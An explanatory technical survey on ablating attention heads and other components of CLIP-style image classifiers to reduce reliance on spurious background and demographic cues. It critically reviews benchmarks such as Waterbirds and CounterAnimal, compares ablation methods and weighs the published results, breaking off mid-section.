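# Removing model components to reduce spurious correlations in image classifiers

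## What is a spurious cue, and what are the components of an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of several categories. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are trained by adjusting millions of numerical weights until the network's answers agree with the labels that people gave to a set of example pictures. Training rewards only this agreement, so if most waterbirds in the examples sit on water, a network can score well by detecting the water instead of the bird's bill or feet.

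Researchers call the water a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the label in the data but does not define it. A network that relies on it will fail on a duck in a forest. The usual remedies are to collect different data or retrain the network. It takes less work to keep the trained weights, find the parts of the network that encode the cue, and switch them off. Judging whether this works requires a measure that detects reliance on the cue and a clear definition of the parts.

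### Groups and worst-group accuracy

The standard measure is worst-group accuracy, which comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They sort images into groups, one for each combination of label and cue, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of these groups.

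Average accuracy can almost completely hide a classifier's errors on that group. In Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues built to study this problem, 95% of the training images of each kind of bird have the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The team trained a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, in the ordinary way. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but only 60.0% on the group where it did worst.

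*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on every Waterbirds group. It used a large version, ViT-L/14, that had not been trained on Waterbirds. The accuracies below come from that paper, and the approximate image counts follow from the 95/5 split.

| Group | Training images in Waterbirds | Accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 |
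|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | about 1,060 | 93.1% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 66.2% |
| Landbird on water | about 180 | 47.7% |
| Landbird on land | about 3,500 | 94.8% |

If the four groups occurred in their training proportions, this classifier would score about 92% on average. On the test set, where half the birds of each kind have the wrong background, Gandelsman and colleagues report 73.1%. A reader can't tell from either average that the classifier does worse than chance on landbirds over water. Sagawa and colleagues weight their average by the training proportions, so averages are also hard to compare across papers.

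Baselines also vary between papers. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports 90.5% accuracy for landbirds on water with OpenAI's original CLIP, and its worst group is waterbirds on land, at 70.1%. For the larger ViT-H/14, Gandelsman and colleagues start from a worst-group accuracy of 37.2%, while Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, start from 50.3%. Both teams took their models from OpenCLIP, an open collection of CLIP models. A ten-point gain can therefore be interpreted only relative to the baseline in the same experiment.

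### Three benchmarks

Waterbirds is a synthetic dataset. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of the photographs in an existing collection and pasted them onto scenes from another, using oceans or natural lakes as water backgrounds and bamboo or broadleaf forests as land backgrounds. Because they chose the background for each bird, they could balance the test set and measure performance on the rare groups with a reasonable number of images. However, the pasted images are less realistic than ordinary photographs, so a classifier that handles them well may still make mistakes on real backgrounds.

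CelebA consists of real photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the spurious cue is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The ordinary ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues reached an accuracy of 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group. The test set keeps the imbalance because more images of blond men can't be made by combining photographs.

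CounterAnimal also contains real photographs, of animals in usual and unusual habitats. Wang, Lin and colleagues (*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, 2024) downloaded 300 to 800 photographs per species from iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife sightings. They discarded unclear pictures, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and kept the species for which one CLIP model's accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each species, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background form the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background form the "hard" group. The dataset covers 45 species, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. For polar bears (the class "ice bear"), the model's accuracy falls from 97.62% on snow to 70.91% on grass.

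The model used for the selection loses 30 percentage points between the halves, but some of that loss results from the selection method itself. The models not used for the selection provide better evidence. Wang and colleagues tested 21 CLIP models in all, and every one lost at least 9 points.

Even a real drop in accuracy may be caused by something other than the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) makes this objection and argues that high accuracy is equally weak evidence that a model relies on the animal. Photographs taken on grass may differ from those taken on snow in distance, pose or light. Waterbirds largely avoids this problem, although its images are artificial. Later work still uses the split largely unchanged. *SwordBench* (2026), for example, trains on the common habitats and tests on the uncommon ones.

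### Inside a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which most experiments on removing components use. A vision transformer processes an image as follows.

1. The network cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches 14 pixels wide gives 256 of them.
2. A learned matrix turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and the network adds a second vector that marks the patch's position.
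3. One extra token joins the sequence. This class token starts out the same for every image, and its final state serves as the summary of the whole picture.
4. The tokens pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small network with two layers of its own).

An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. For a given token, each head computes a weight for every token in the sequence, and these weights sum to one. The head multiplies every token by its own learned matrix, which is the same for all tokens, and takes the weighted sum of the results. A head can therefore carry information from the water at the edge of the picture into the class token. The MLP block handles each token separately.

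The attention and MLP blocks each add their output to the tokens instead of overwriting them, and the running total is called the residual stream. If z is the class token before a layer, the attention block changes it to z plus the attention output, and the MLP block then adds its own output to that sum.

The class token starts identical for every image and MLP blocks never mix tokens, so all information about the background must reach the class token through attention heads. This is one reason researchers focus on heads as candidates for removal. There are many heads to consider. The Base model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 144 (12 layers of 12), the Large model has 384 (24 layers of 16), and the Huge model has 512 (32 layers of 16).

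A component can also be as small as a neuron, a single unit inside an MLP block. In convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, the natural component is the filter, a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image to map where a pattern occurs.

### CLIP and zero-shot classification

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which has one network for images and one for text. Both networks output vectors in the same space. They were trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Training moves each image's vector towards the vector of its own text and away from the vectors of the other texts in the batch.

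CLIP can then classify images without further training, which is called "zero-shot" classification. The user writes a description for each class, such as "An image of a waterbird" and "An image of a landbird". CLIP turns each description into a vector and assigns the image to the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The image vector's length is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the result.

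### Splitting a class score into contributions from heads

Because every block only adds to the residual stream, one can write the final class token as a sum of everything that went into it. Gandelsman and colleagues used this fact to take CLIP's output apart. Let c be the initial class token, a(l,h) the output of head h in layer l at the class token, and m(l) the output of the MLP block in layer l. CLIP multiplies the final class token by a learned matrix P to move it into the space that images and texts share. Multiplication by a matrix distributes over a sum, so the image vector r is

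r = P·c + Σ P·a(l,h) + Σ P·m(l)

where the first sum runs over all heads in all layers and the second over all MLP blocks. The score of class y is the inner product of r with the text vector t(y), scaled to length one. This too distributes over the sum:

score(y) = t(y)·P·c + Σ t(y)·P·a(l,h) + Σ t(y)·P·m(l)

Each term in the first sum is the amount by which one head raises or lowers the score of class y. Yeo and colleagues subtract each head's term for the rival class from its term for the class of interest. These differences, the MLP terms and the constant add up to the logit difference, which determines the predicted class when there are two classes.

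In an invented example, CLIP classifies an image of a landbird over water. Three heads contribute +0.03, +0.01 and −0.06 to the score of "landbird" minus the score of "waterbird", and everything else cancels out. The total is −0.02, so CLIP answers "waterbird". Without the third head, the total would be +0.04 and the answer would be correct, which is why removing heads is appealing. But the −0.06 doesn't show whether the third head responds to the water or to a bill that resembles a duck's.

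The formula needs a correction for layer normalisation, a step that rescales a vector using its own mean and standard deviation. Many versions of CLIP apply it to the final class token just before P. Gandelsman and colleagues record the mean and standard deviation for each image, treat them as constants, fold the scaling into P and divide the remaining constant equally among the terms. The sum is then exact for that image. It is no longer quite exact if someone removes a head and the network recomputes the normalisation, because the mean and standard deviation shift. The normalisation steps before each attention and MLP block need no correction, since the sum includes only the blocks' outputs.

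A more serious limit is that the split covers only direct effects. A head in layer 5 may add little directly to the final vector but supply information that a head in layer 22 needs, and the formula counts the resulting effect only under layer 22. Gandelsman and colleagues found that direct effects come almost entirely from the last four attention layers. When they replaced the direct contributions of all MLP blocks in ViT-L/14 with their averages, accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of 1,000 object classes, only fell from 75.25% to 74.12%. The MLP blocks still fed the later heads as usual in this test, so the result does not show that the model can do without them. Because direct effects are concentrated in the last four attention layers, much of the later work on ViT-L/14 considers just the 64 heads in those layers, 16 in each.

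The same algebra works for other plain vision transformers, but *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) points out that it does not carry over directly to designs that restrict attention to windows of the image. For the versions of CLIP built on a ResNet, *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) splits the output by neuron-head pairs. The reason given in the paper is that a model has few heads compared with the number of concepts it represents, so a single head encodes several.

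### Where the cue comes from

A classifier can learn a spurious cue from a benchmark's training set or from other data. Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 learned to rely on backgrounds from Waterbirds, where the 95/5 split made the background a good predictor. Zero-shot CLIP never trained on Waterbirds, so its reliance on backgrounds must come from the web images and captions it was trained on, where ducks and lakes presumably appear together often.

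A model trained on a dataset can learn a bias that a zero-shot model doesn't show on the same data. A ResNet-50 trained on CelebA develops a severe gender bias in judging hair colour. Yeo and colleagues found no significant such bias in zero-shot CLIP and left CelebA out of their evaluation.

Researchers disagree about whether broad pretraining makes a model more robust overall. The original CLIP paper claims that zero-shot CLIP is much more robust than ImageNet-trained models of equal accuracy. Wang and colleagues reply that the usual tests target the weaknesses of ImageNet models, and they find the opposite ranking on their own test, CounterAnimal. They deliberately slanted CounterAnimal the other way by choosing photographs based on a CLIP model's failures. Each kind of model probably relies on the cues in its own training data. Adding more of the same data did not reliably reduce the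 drop in accuracy on CounterAnimal, but larger models and more carefully filtered data generally did.

Many practical systems combine both origins, with a small classifier trained on top of CLIP's image vectors. Yeo and colleagues trained such a classifier, known as a probe, on the skewed Waterbirds data and compared it with zero-shot CLIP. With ViT-B/16, the probe raised average accuracy from 72.1% to 78.5% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 49.7% to 35.2%. With ViT-L/14, it raised both, with worst-group accuracy going from 44.5% to 62.5%. Training on biased data can therefore lower or raise worst-group accuracy relative to zero-shot use. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations*, by You, Min and colleagues, plots CLIP's image vectors before and after tuning on Waterbirds. In both cases the images separate by background rather than by bird. Such plots show that the vectors contain information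 about the background, but not that the classifier uses it.

Where a bias comes from affects how much of it removing components can fix. In zero-shot CLIP, the reliance on the background comes from what the heads and MLP blocks add to the image vector and how that aligns with the text vectors. Full training on a biased dataset can change every component in the network. Training a probe leaves CLIP's heads unchanged, so any bias it adds is in the probe's own weights.

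## How is a component removed or turned down?

To remove a head from a trained network, a researcher overwrites its output while the network runs. The researcher must choose the replacement value and whether later layers receive it. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the choice of replacement can change which components seem to matter, even for the same model and task.

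### What replaces the output

Write a(x) for the component's output on image x. These are the common methods.

| Method | a(x) becomes | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | A vector of zeros is neutral |
| Mean ablation | ā = (1/N) Σ a(xᵢ), over N reference images | The average output is neutral |
| Resample ablation | a(x′), where x′ is another image | The cue in x′ is unrelated to the cue in x |
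| Zeroed weights | W·u(x) with W = 0, where W is the component's output matrix and u(x) its input | Same as zero ablation, for every future image |
| Scaling | α·a(x), with α between 0 and 1 | The output is useful but too strong |

Replacing a component's value can do damage by removing information the network needs or by inserting false information. Li and Janson (2024) call these effects deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. With spoofing, the new value may make the network treat the image like a different one, or it may conflict with the other components' values and produce activations that never occurred in training.

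Zero ablation risks spoofing because the zero point is arbitrary, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Suppose a head adds roughly the same vector v to the residual stream for every image. The later layers were trained on a stream that contains v. Zeroing the head removes v, which shifts the input of every later layer even if the head is irrelevant to the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) calls zero ablation too aggressive for this reason. In its experiments, a reduced language model needed more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

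Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference images. This removes only what varies across those images and keeps what they have in common. The average can still be a vector that no real image produces. For example, if an attention head outputs one vector for water and another for land, the mean lies somewhere between them.

Resample ablation replaces a head's output with a vector that the head produced on another image. This vector may be inconsistent with the rest of the network. For example, one head's output may encode water while the others encode grass. The result also depends on which image is used. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) resampled from 15 alternative prompts for each ablation in a language model, and the results still varied substantially between prompts.

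A more careful version picks an x′ that matches x in everything except the feature under study. Li and Janson point out that such pairs are hard to construct for many tasks. Waterbirds is an exception, because one can paste the same bird onto the other background. The inserted value still depends on x, so this method is only a partial ablation by Li and Janson's definition.

Setting a head's whole output matrix to zero gives the same result as zero ablation. Zeroing only some of the head's weights distorts its output, but the output still depends on the image. For a single neuron, zeroing the outgoing weights removes its effect on the rest of the network, while zeroing the incoming weights leaves it at a constant value set by its bias.

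Scaling weakens a component's output but keeps the information in it, so it isn't ablation in the strict sense. Replacing a(x) with α·a(x) changes the output by (1 − α)·a(x), which disturbs later layers very little when α is near 1 but causes the same problem as zero ablation when α is small. Shrinking the output towards its mean ā, by replacing a(x) with ā + α·(a(x) − ā), avoids this problem.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, use a similar formula on language models:

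a(x) + k·(a(x′) − a(x))

Here x′ is a matched input of the opposite class. At k = 0 the component is intact, and at k = 1 it has the value from x′. Between these limits, the response was roughly linear in k for 68 of the 81 downstream directions they tested. Beyond k = 1 the response levelled off. They argue that zero, mean and resample ablation are all doses on this scale, but that the dose is set by the data rather than the experimenter.

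The choice of replacement can matter more than the removal itself. Li and Janson used gradient descent, starting from the mean, to search for the constant that harms the model least. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model, using sentences it must complete with the right person's name. For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 17.7% of the damage from resampling and 33.0% of the damage from mean ablation. Most of the apparent importance of a typical component therefore came from spoofing.

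Their constant is not necessarily the right choice for removing a spurious cue, because it keeps the predictions as close as possible to the original model's, including those that the removal is meant to change.

### Editing the final sum or the forward pass

The image vector r of CLIP is a sum of contributions, and P·a(l,h) is the contribution of head h in layer l. One can run the network normally and then swap that one term:

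r′ = r − P·a(l,h) + P·ā(l,h)

All other terms keep their original values. Alternatively, one can replace a(l,h) during the forward pass and recompute every later layer from the altered tokens.

These procedures measure different quantities. Let D be the logit difference for an image and ã the replacement value. The definitions of McGrath and colleagues then amount to:

total effect = D(head set to ã, later layers recomputed) − D(original)

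direct effect = D(head set to ã, all other outputs held fixed) − D(original)

Editing the forward pass gives the total effect, and editing the final sum gives the direct effect. (The match is exact for the sum if the final layer normalisation also keeps its original mean and standard deviation.)

Editing the sum can't push later activations outside their normal range, because no later layer receives the new value. Only the final image vector may become unusual. This method also takes less compute. After one pass per image, a researcher can store the 384 head contributions of ViT-L/14 and test any combination by addition, whereas forward-pass ablation needs a new run for each combination. Kadem and Zheng (2026) state in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that testing heads one at a time takes one evaluation per head.

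A forward edit also has to replace a head's output at more tokens. The final sum includes only the head's output at the class token, but the head also changes the patch tokens, which later heads use. A 224-pixel image in ViT-L/14 has 257 tokens, and each needs a replacement value.

The total effect can be much larger than the direct effect. In the 7-billion-parameter language model that McGrath and colleagues studied, ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. For very late layers, only the direct effect was appreciable, since little comes after them. In CLIP, only one MLP block and the final normalisation follow a head in the last attention layer. The total effect can also be smaller, because later components may make up for the loss (self-repair).

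Editing the sum leaves the tokens unchanged, so a later head may still use background information that the ablated head wrote to them. Editing the forward pass prevents this, but it also changes every other downstream computation that used the head's output.

Miller and colleagues describe an option in between, changing only what one component passes to one later component. They found that such choices strongly affect results. Earlier researchers had identified a set of GPT-2 heads that recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference on the name-completion task when everything else was mean-ablated. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the median recovery well above 100%.

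### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the total is the waterbird logit minus the landbird logit, so CLIP answers "waterbird" when the total is positive. Both images show waterbirds. The edit replaces the background head's term in the final sum with a mean of 0.

| | Waterbird on land | Unclear waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|
| Shape head | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Background head | −1.0 | +1.0 |
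| Everything else | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Total before ablation | −0.3 (wrong) | +0.9 (right) |
| Total after ablation | +0.7 (right) | −0.1 (wrong) |

In the first image, the background outweighed good evidence about the bird's shape, and after ablation the classification depends on that evidence. In the second, the shape evidence was poor and the classifier was correct only because of the background. Ablation can therefore raise accuracy on waterbirds over land and lower it on waterbirds over water.

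Scaling does better on these two images. With α = 0.5, the totals are +0.2 and +0.4, and both answers are right. Both are also right for any other α between 0.1 and 0.7. Other images would give a different range, so choosing α requires examples with known labels.

Resampling does worse than mean ablation. If half the replacement images show water (+1.0) and half show land (−1.0), the waterbird on land gets a total of +1.7 or −0.3. The average is the same +0.7, but the classifier misclassifies the image half the time.

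### Why the images behind the mean matter

The example assumed that the background head's average contribution is 0. Call this average m. After ablation every image receives the same m, so CLIP answers "waterbird" whenever

shape + everything else > −m

A non-zero m therefore moves the decision threshold. For edits to the final sum in a two-class task, this is the only difference between zero ablation and mean ablation, so both rank the images by logit difference in the same order.

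In the Waterbirds training set, about 74% of images have a land background and 26% have water. If the head contributes −1.0 on land and +1.0 on water, its training average is −0.48. Replacing its output with this average adds −0.48 to every image's total, so the rest of the network must contribute more than +0.48 for the image to be classified as a waterbird. The clear waterbird on land is still classified correctly, with a total of +0.22. A fainter one, with +0.3 from the shape head and +0.1 from everything else, ends up at −0.08 and is misclassified, although it would have been classified correctly with a mean of 0. On the scale of Ahmad and colleagues, this mean moves the head's output 26% of the way towards the water value for land images, and 74% of the way towards the land value for water images.

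Replacing the head's output with its average over water scenes alone would be worse. The head would no longer respond to the background, but it would add +1.0 to every image's score, as if every image showed water. A landbird with −0.6 from the shape head and +0.1 from everything else would then get +0.5 and be classified as a waterbird on any background.

A balanced set of backgrounds avoids the bias in this example. The number of images also matters. Miller and colleagues found that the score of the GPT-2 heads rose steadily as the average included more prompts.

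A threshold shift can also look like successful debiasing. On Waterbirds, zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14 is least accurate on landbirds on water, at 47.7%. Anything that pushes all answers towards "landbird" will raise that number, whatever the ablated heads encode. One can check for this by adding the same constant to the intact model's logit difference and measuring how much of the gain this reproduces.

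### Ablating CLIP layer by layer

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* used mean ablation of direct effects to find which layers contribute to the image vector. It tested three OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B, a dataset of about two billion captioned images. The team replaced each component's term in the final sum with that term's mean over the ImageNet validation images, then measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

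The first test replaced the terms of all MLP blocks at once. The second replaced the part of the attention output that the class token draws from itself rather than from the image patches. The third combined both edits.

| Model | Intact | MLP terms averaged | Class token's own part averaged | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 69.37% | 67.32% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 74.38% | 73.87% |
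| ViT-H/14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.89% | 76.29% |

Averaging the MLP terms lowers performance by 1.1 to 3.2 points. Even with both edits, no model loses more than 3 points. Nearly all the useful direct contribution must therefore come from what the attention heads collect from the patches.

The team traced these direct effects to the last four attention layers by averaging the attention layers cumulatively, from the first layer up to a chosen one. Accuracy hardly changed until the averaging reached those four layers, and then it fell drastically.

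As with the MLP blocks, this doesn't mean the early attention layers are unnecessary, because they still ran normally and transformed the patch tokens that the late heads take as input.

A follow-up study measured part of this indirect influence. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, examined OpenAI's 12-layer ViT-B/32. They traced what each MLP neuron contributes to the image vector through later attention heads, and replaced those contributions with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet training images. Doing this for all the neurons in layer 9 reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. Ablating the same neurons in the forward pass reduced accuracy only to 52.3%, and the paper attributes this smaller drop to self-repair.

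The largest losses came from MLP layers 8 to 10 (counting from 0), just before the attention layers with the strongest direct effects. The late heads therefore rely heavily on the output of MLP blocks whose own terms in the final sum hardly vary between images. A background cue may likewise form in an early layer and reach the image vector only through late heads. Editing the early layer's term in the sum would then barely affect the cue, and removing it at its source would require editing the forward pass.

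## Can heads be chosen by what they encode?

If a classifier relies on backgrounds, the heads that encode backgrounds are the natural candidates for removal. A trained network doesn't come with labels for its heads, so a researcher first has to work out what each one responds to. In ViT-L/14, this means describing at least the 64 heads in the last four attention layers, which account for most of the direct effects.

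### How TextSpan describes a head

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* introduced TextSpan, an algorithm that describes heads in words. A head's contribution to the image vector, P·a(l,h), lies in the same space as CLIP's text vectors. Every sentence therefore defines a direction in that space, and one can measure how much the head's contribution varies along it across images.

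1. Run CLIP on a large set of images and store the head's contribution c for each one.
2. Turn each sentence in a pool of descriptions into a text vector, and project it onto the space that the head's contributions span. Call the result r.
3. For each description, take the inner product of r with every c and compute the variance of these numbers across the images. Select the description with the highest variance and call its vector r*.
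4. Remove that direction from every contribution, replacing c with c − (⟨c, r*⟩ / ‖r*‖²)·r*. Remove it from the description vectors in the same way.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list has the desired length.

ChatGPT wrote the 3,498 sentences in the pool. The team first asked it for general image descriptions, then for more examples of patterns the team had noticed, such as colours and letters. A head's list can't include a property that no sentence in the pool describes.

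An invented example in two dimensions shows why step 4 matters. A head's contributions for four images are (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The pool contains "park" at (1, 0), "street" at (0.8, 0.6) and "red" at (0, 1). The variances of the contributions along these vectors are 4.5, 3.06 and 0.5, so TextSpan selects "park" first. Removing that direction reduces "street" to (0, 0.6), with a variance of 0.18, so TextSpan selects "red" next. Without step 4, the list could fill up with near-synonyms of "park". However, TextSpan chooses each later sentence using only the part of its vector that remains after the earlier removals, while a person reading the list sees the whole sentence.

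A person then reads each list and names the head's role. One head's list begins with "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", so the team called it a shape head. Another begins with "Urban park greenery", "Cozy home interior" and "Urban subway station", so the team labelled it "Locations". Many heads have no such theme. The team suggests that these heads may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack the right sentences, or that some heads make sense only in combination with other heads.

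To check the lists, the team replaced each late head's contribution with its projection onto 60 descriptions and replaced the remaining terms in the sum with their averages. ViT-L/14 reached 72.77% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. Sixty descriptions per head therefore capture most of what the model needs for this task. The test provides little evidence about the one-word labels, which people assign after reading the top of each list.

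### Removing location heads on Waterbirds

The team used these labels to select all heads with a "geolocation" or "image-location" role, mean-ablated their direct contributions, and measured zero-shot accuracy on Waterbirds. As a control, it ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times, and reported the best result.

| | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 86.1% → 80.5% | 93.1% → 92.1% | 69.8% → 62.3% |
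| Waterbird on land | 63.5% → 81.6% | 66.2% → 77.8% | 37.2% → 43.3% |
| Landbird on water | 45.6% → 57.5% | 47.7% → 72.9% | 71.0% → 87.9% |
| Landbird on land | 96.1% → 94.3% | 94.8% → 94.9% | 96.4% → 98.0% |
| Average | 76.7% → 83.8% | 73.1% → 84.2% | 77.0% → 84.1% |
| Worst group | 45.6% → 57.5% | 47.7% → 72.9% | 37.2% → 43.3% |
| Worst group, best random draw | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |

The pattern across groups is better evidence than the worst-group figures alone. Both groups with a mismatched background improved in all three models, so the ablation did weaken the influence of the background. If it had only moved the decision threshold towards "landbird", accuracy would have risen for landbirds and fallen for waterbirds. Some of the losses on waterbirds over water are expected, because the ablation removed a cue that used to help there.

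The main text describes mean ablation, but a table caption in the appendix describes zeroing the heads' direct effects. For edits to the final sum in a two-class task, the two methods differ only in where they put the decision threshold, so the choice between them can't explain why accuracy rose in both mismatched groups.

The benefit varies a lot with the model. ViT-L/14 gained 25.2 points in its worst group, while ViT-H/14 gained 6.1 and still misclassified most waterbirds on land.

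Removing heads at random accounts for some of this gain. On ViT-L/14, removing the location heads raised worst-group accuracy by 25 points, 15 more than the best of five random draws. On the other two models, the margin over the best draw was 5 to 6 points. Comparing against the best draw is a demanding test, but five draws are few, and a set of heads with no special role would beat all five about one time in six. The location heads did so in all three models, which makes luck an unlikely explanation.

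The paper describes the control only as ten random heads. If the team drew them from all 24 layers of ViT-L/14, an average of fewer than two would have come from the last four layers. Most of the others would have had almost no direct effect, which would make the control too easy to beat. A fairer control would use random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones.

### The re-run and the role of hand labelling

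Yeo and colleagues ran TextSpan again as a baseline for their method, Locate-Then-Correct. They used the same three model sizes and added the CounterAnimal dataset, testing on its photographs of animals in unusual habitats.

| Model | Worst group, Waterbirds | Gain in the re-run | Gain in the original | CounterAnimal, hard photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% → 62.3% | 12.6 points | 11.9 points | 54.8% → 52.6% |
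| ViT-L/14 | 44.5% → 61.8% | 17.3 points | 25.2 points | 66.1% → 62.5% |
| ViT-H/14 | 50.3% → 58.7% | 8.4 points | 6.1 points | 72.7% → 71.4% |

All three models improved again on Waterbirds. The gain was slightly larger than before for two of them and clearly smaller for ViT-L/14, the model behind the original headline figure.

Hand labelling may explain part of the difference. Yeo and colleagues point out that the labels depend on individual interpretation, so two people may select different heads from the same lists. For example, in the published lists for ViT-L/14, one head in the last layer has "Intertwined tree branches", "Flowing water bodies" and "A meadow" among its top five descriptions. A reader could call this a nature head and keep it, or call it a location head and remove it. On Waterbirds, a head that separates water from trees may matter a great deal. Another head combines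 "Submerged underwater scene" and "Wildlife in their natural habitat" with two descriptions of artworks. The original paper also lists head 3 of layer 22 under "Objects" in one table but shows it as a location head in a figure, though this may be a slip.

Labelling can't fully explain the difference, because the two teams' baselines already differ, most of all for ViT-H/14. The teams may have used different trained weights or worded the class descriptions differently. To isolate the effect of labelling, several people would have to label the same lists and run the same model with each resulting set of heads.

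On CounterAnimal, removing the location heads lowered accuracy on the hard photographs in all three models. Yeo and colleagues also report a wider gap in accuracy between the easy and hard photographs. For each model, accuracy on the hard photographs and the gap add up to the same total before and after the edit (75.9% for ViT-B/16), so the team must have calculated both gaps from the unedited model's accuracy on the easy photographs. The wider gap is therefore not separate evidence, and the edited models may also have become worse on the easy photographs.

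One likely reason for the loss is that the task is much harder. CLIP has to choose among 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of two kinds of bird, so information that is useless on Waterbirds may help rule out hundreds of wrong answers. Heads labeled "location" may also carry some information about the animal itself.

### Replacing the human labeller

Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, automated the labelling and added the Concept Consistency Score, which measures how well each label fits. TextSpan first supplies five descriptions of a head. ChatGPT then proposes one concept that covers them, guided by five hand-labelled examples. Three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet) judge whether each description fits the concept. The score is the number of descriptions, from 0 to 5, that all three accept.

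For example, one head labeled "Animals" scored 5, and its descriptions include a donkey, a penguin and a close-up of a reptile. Another, labeled "Professions", scored at most 1 because its descriptions include Italian pizzerias, a motorsport race and a leg. To check the judges, one of the researchers rated 100 descriptions by hand. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This makes the labels repeatable, but one rater from the research team can't show how much independent people would disagree.

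The team tested whether the score identifies important heads in six CLIP models. It removed heads by setting their attention weights to zero, which it calls soft pruning and is equivalent to zero ablation. Removing all heads with a score of 5 from OpenAI's ViT-B/16 cut accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, from 68.22% to 51.70%. Removing the heads with a score of 0 or 1 cut it only to 65.38%. In OpenAI's ViT-L/14, accuracy fell from 78.28% to 75.66% without the heads that scored 5, and to 77.55% without those that scored 0 or 1.

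These comparisons involve different numbers of heads. In the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, the reported proportions correspond to 21 heads with the top score and three with a score of 0 or 1. The better control removes an equal number of randomly chosen heads without the top score, with results averaged over five draws. Madasu and colleagues report that this did much less damage than removing the top-scoring heads, although the difference was smaller in the larger models.

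The labels also had some predictive value. When the team removed only the location heads from ViT-B/16, accuracy at naming the country where a photograph was taken fell from 22.81% to 14.09%. Removing heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. Nine of the 16 heads with the top score in OpenAI's ViT-L/14 are labelled "Locations". The heads one would remove to correct a background bias are therefore often needed for CLIP's other tasks.

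Madasu and colleagues also argue that the same heads carry social bias. They searched FairFace, a collection of face photographs with race and gender labels, for images matching 104 occupations. They then measured MaxSkew, which rises as one group becomes over-represented among the top results. Removing the consistent heads from OpenAI's ViT-B/16 lowered MaxSkew from 64.61 to 55.55 for race and from 40.19 to 38.21 for gender.

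The paper's tables contain exceptions to the reduction it describes as consistent across models. The race score rose for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, from 59.28 to 59.75. For three other models, the gender score fell by less than half a point. On a second dataset, SocialCounterFactuals, the gender score of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 rose from 0.81 to 2.03.

The bias results have no random-head control, which is a bigger problem. A model that has become worse at recognising occupations will return more arbitrary faces, which are less skewed. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 had the largest fall in the race score, and it also lost a large part of its accuracy. Damaging the consistent heads often reduces bias and accuracy together, but the experiments don't establish that these heads are the main source of the bias.

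### Ranking heads by gender and age

Yeo and colleagues also applied TextSpan to gender. They measured how much accuracy differed between the genders on generated images of men and women in each of 177 occupations. Removing the heads with gender labels reduced the average difference from 16.3 to 11.0 points for ViT-B/16, from 12.9 to 10.2 for ViT-L/14 and from 15.2 to 12.7 for ViT-H/14. The improvement is consistent, but they reported no control that removed random heads in the same way.

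Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) included such a control in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*. They audited ViT-L/14 on 25,416 photographs of people in 42 professions from FACET, a benchmark with gender and age labels.

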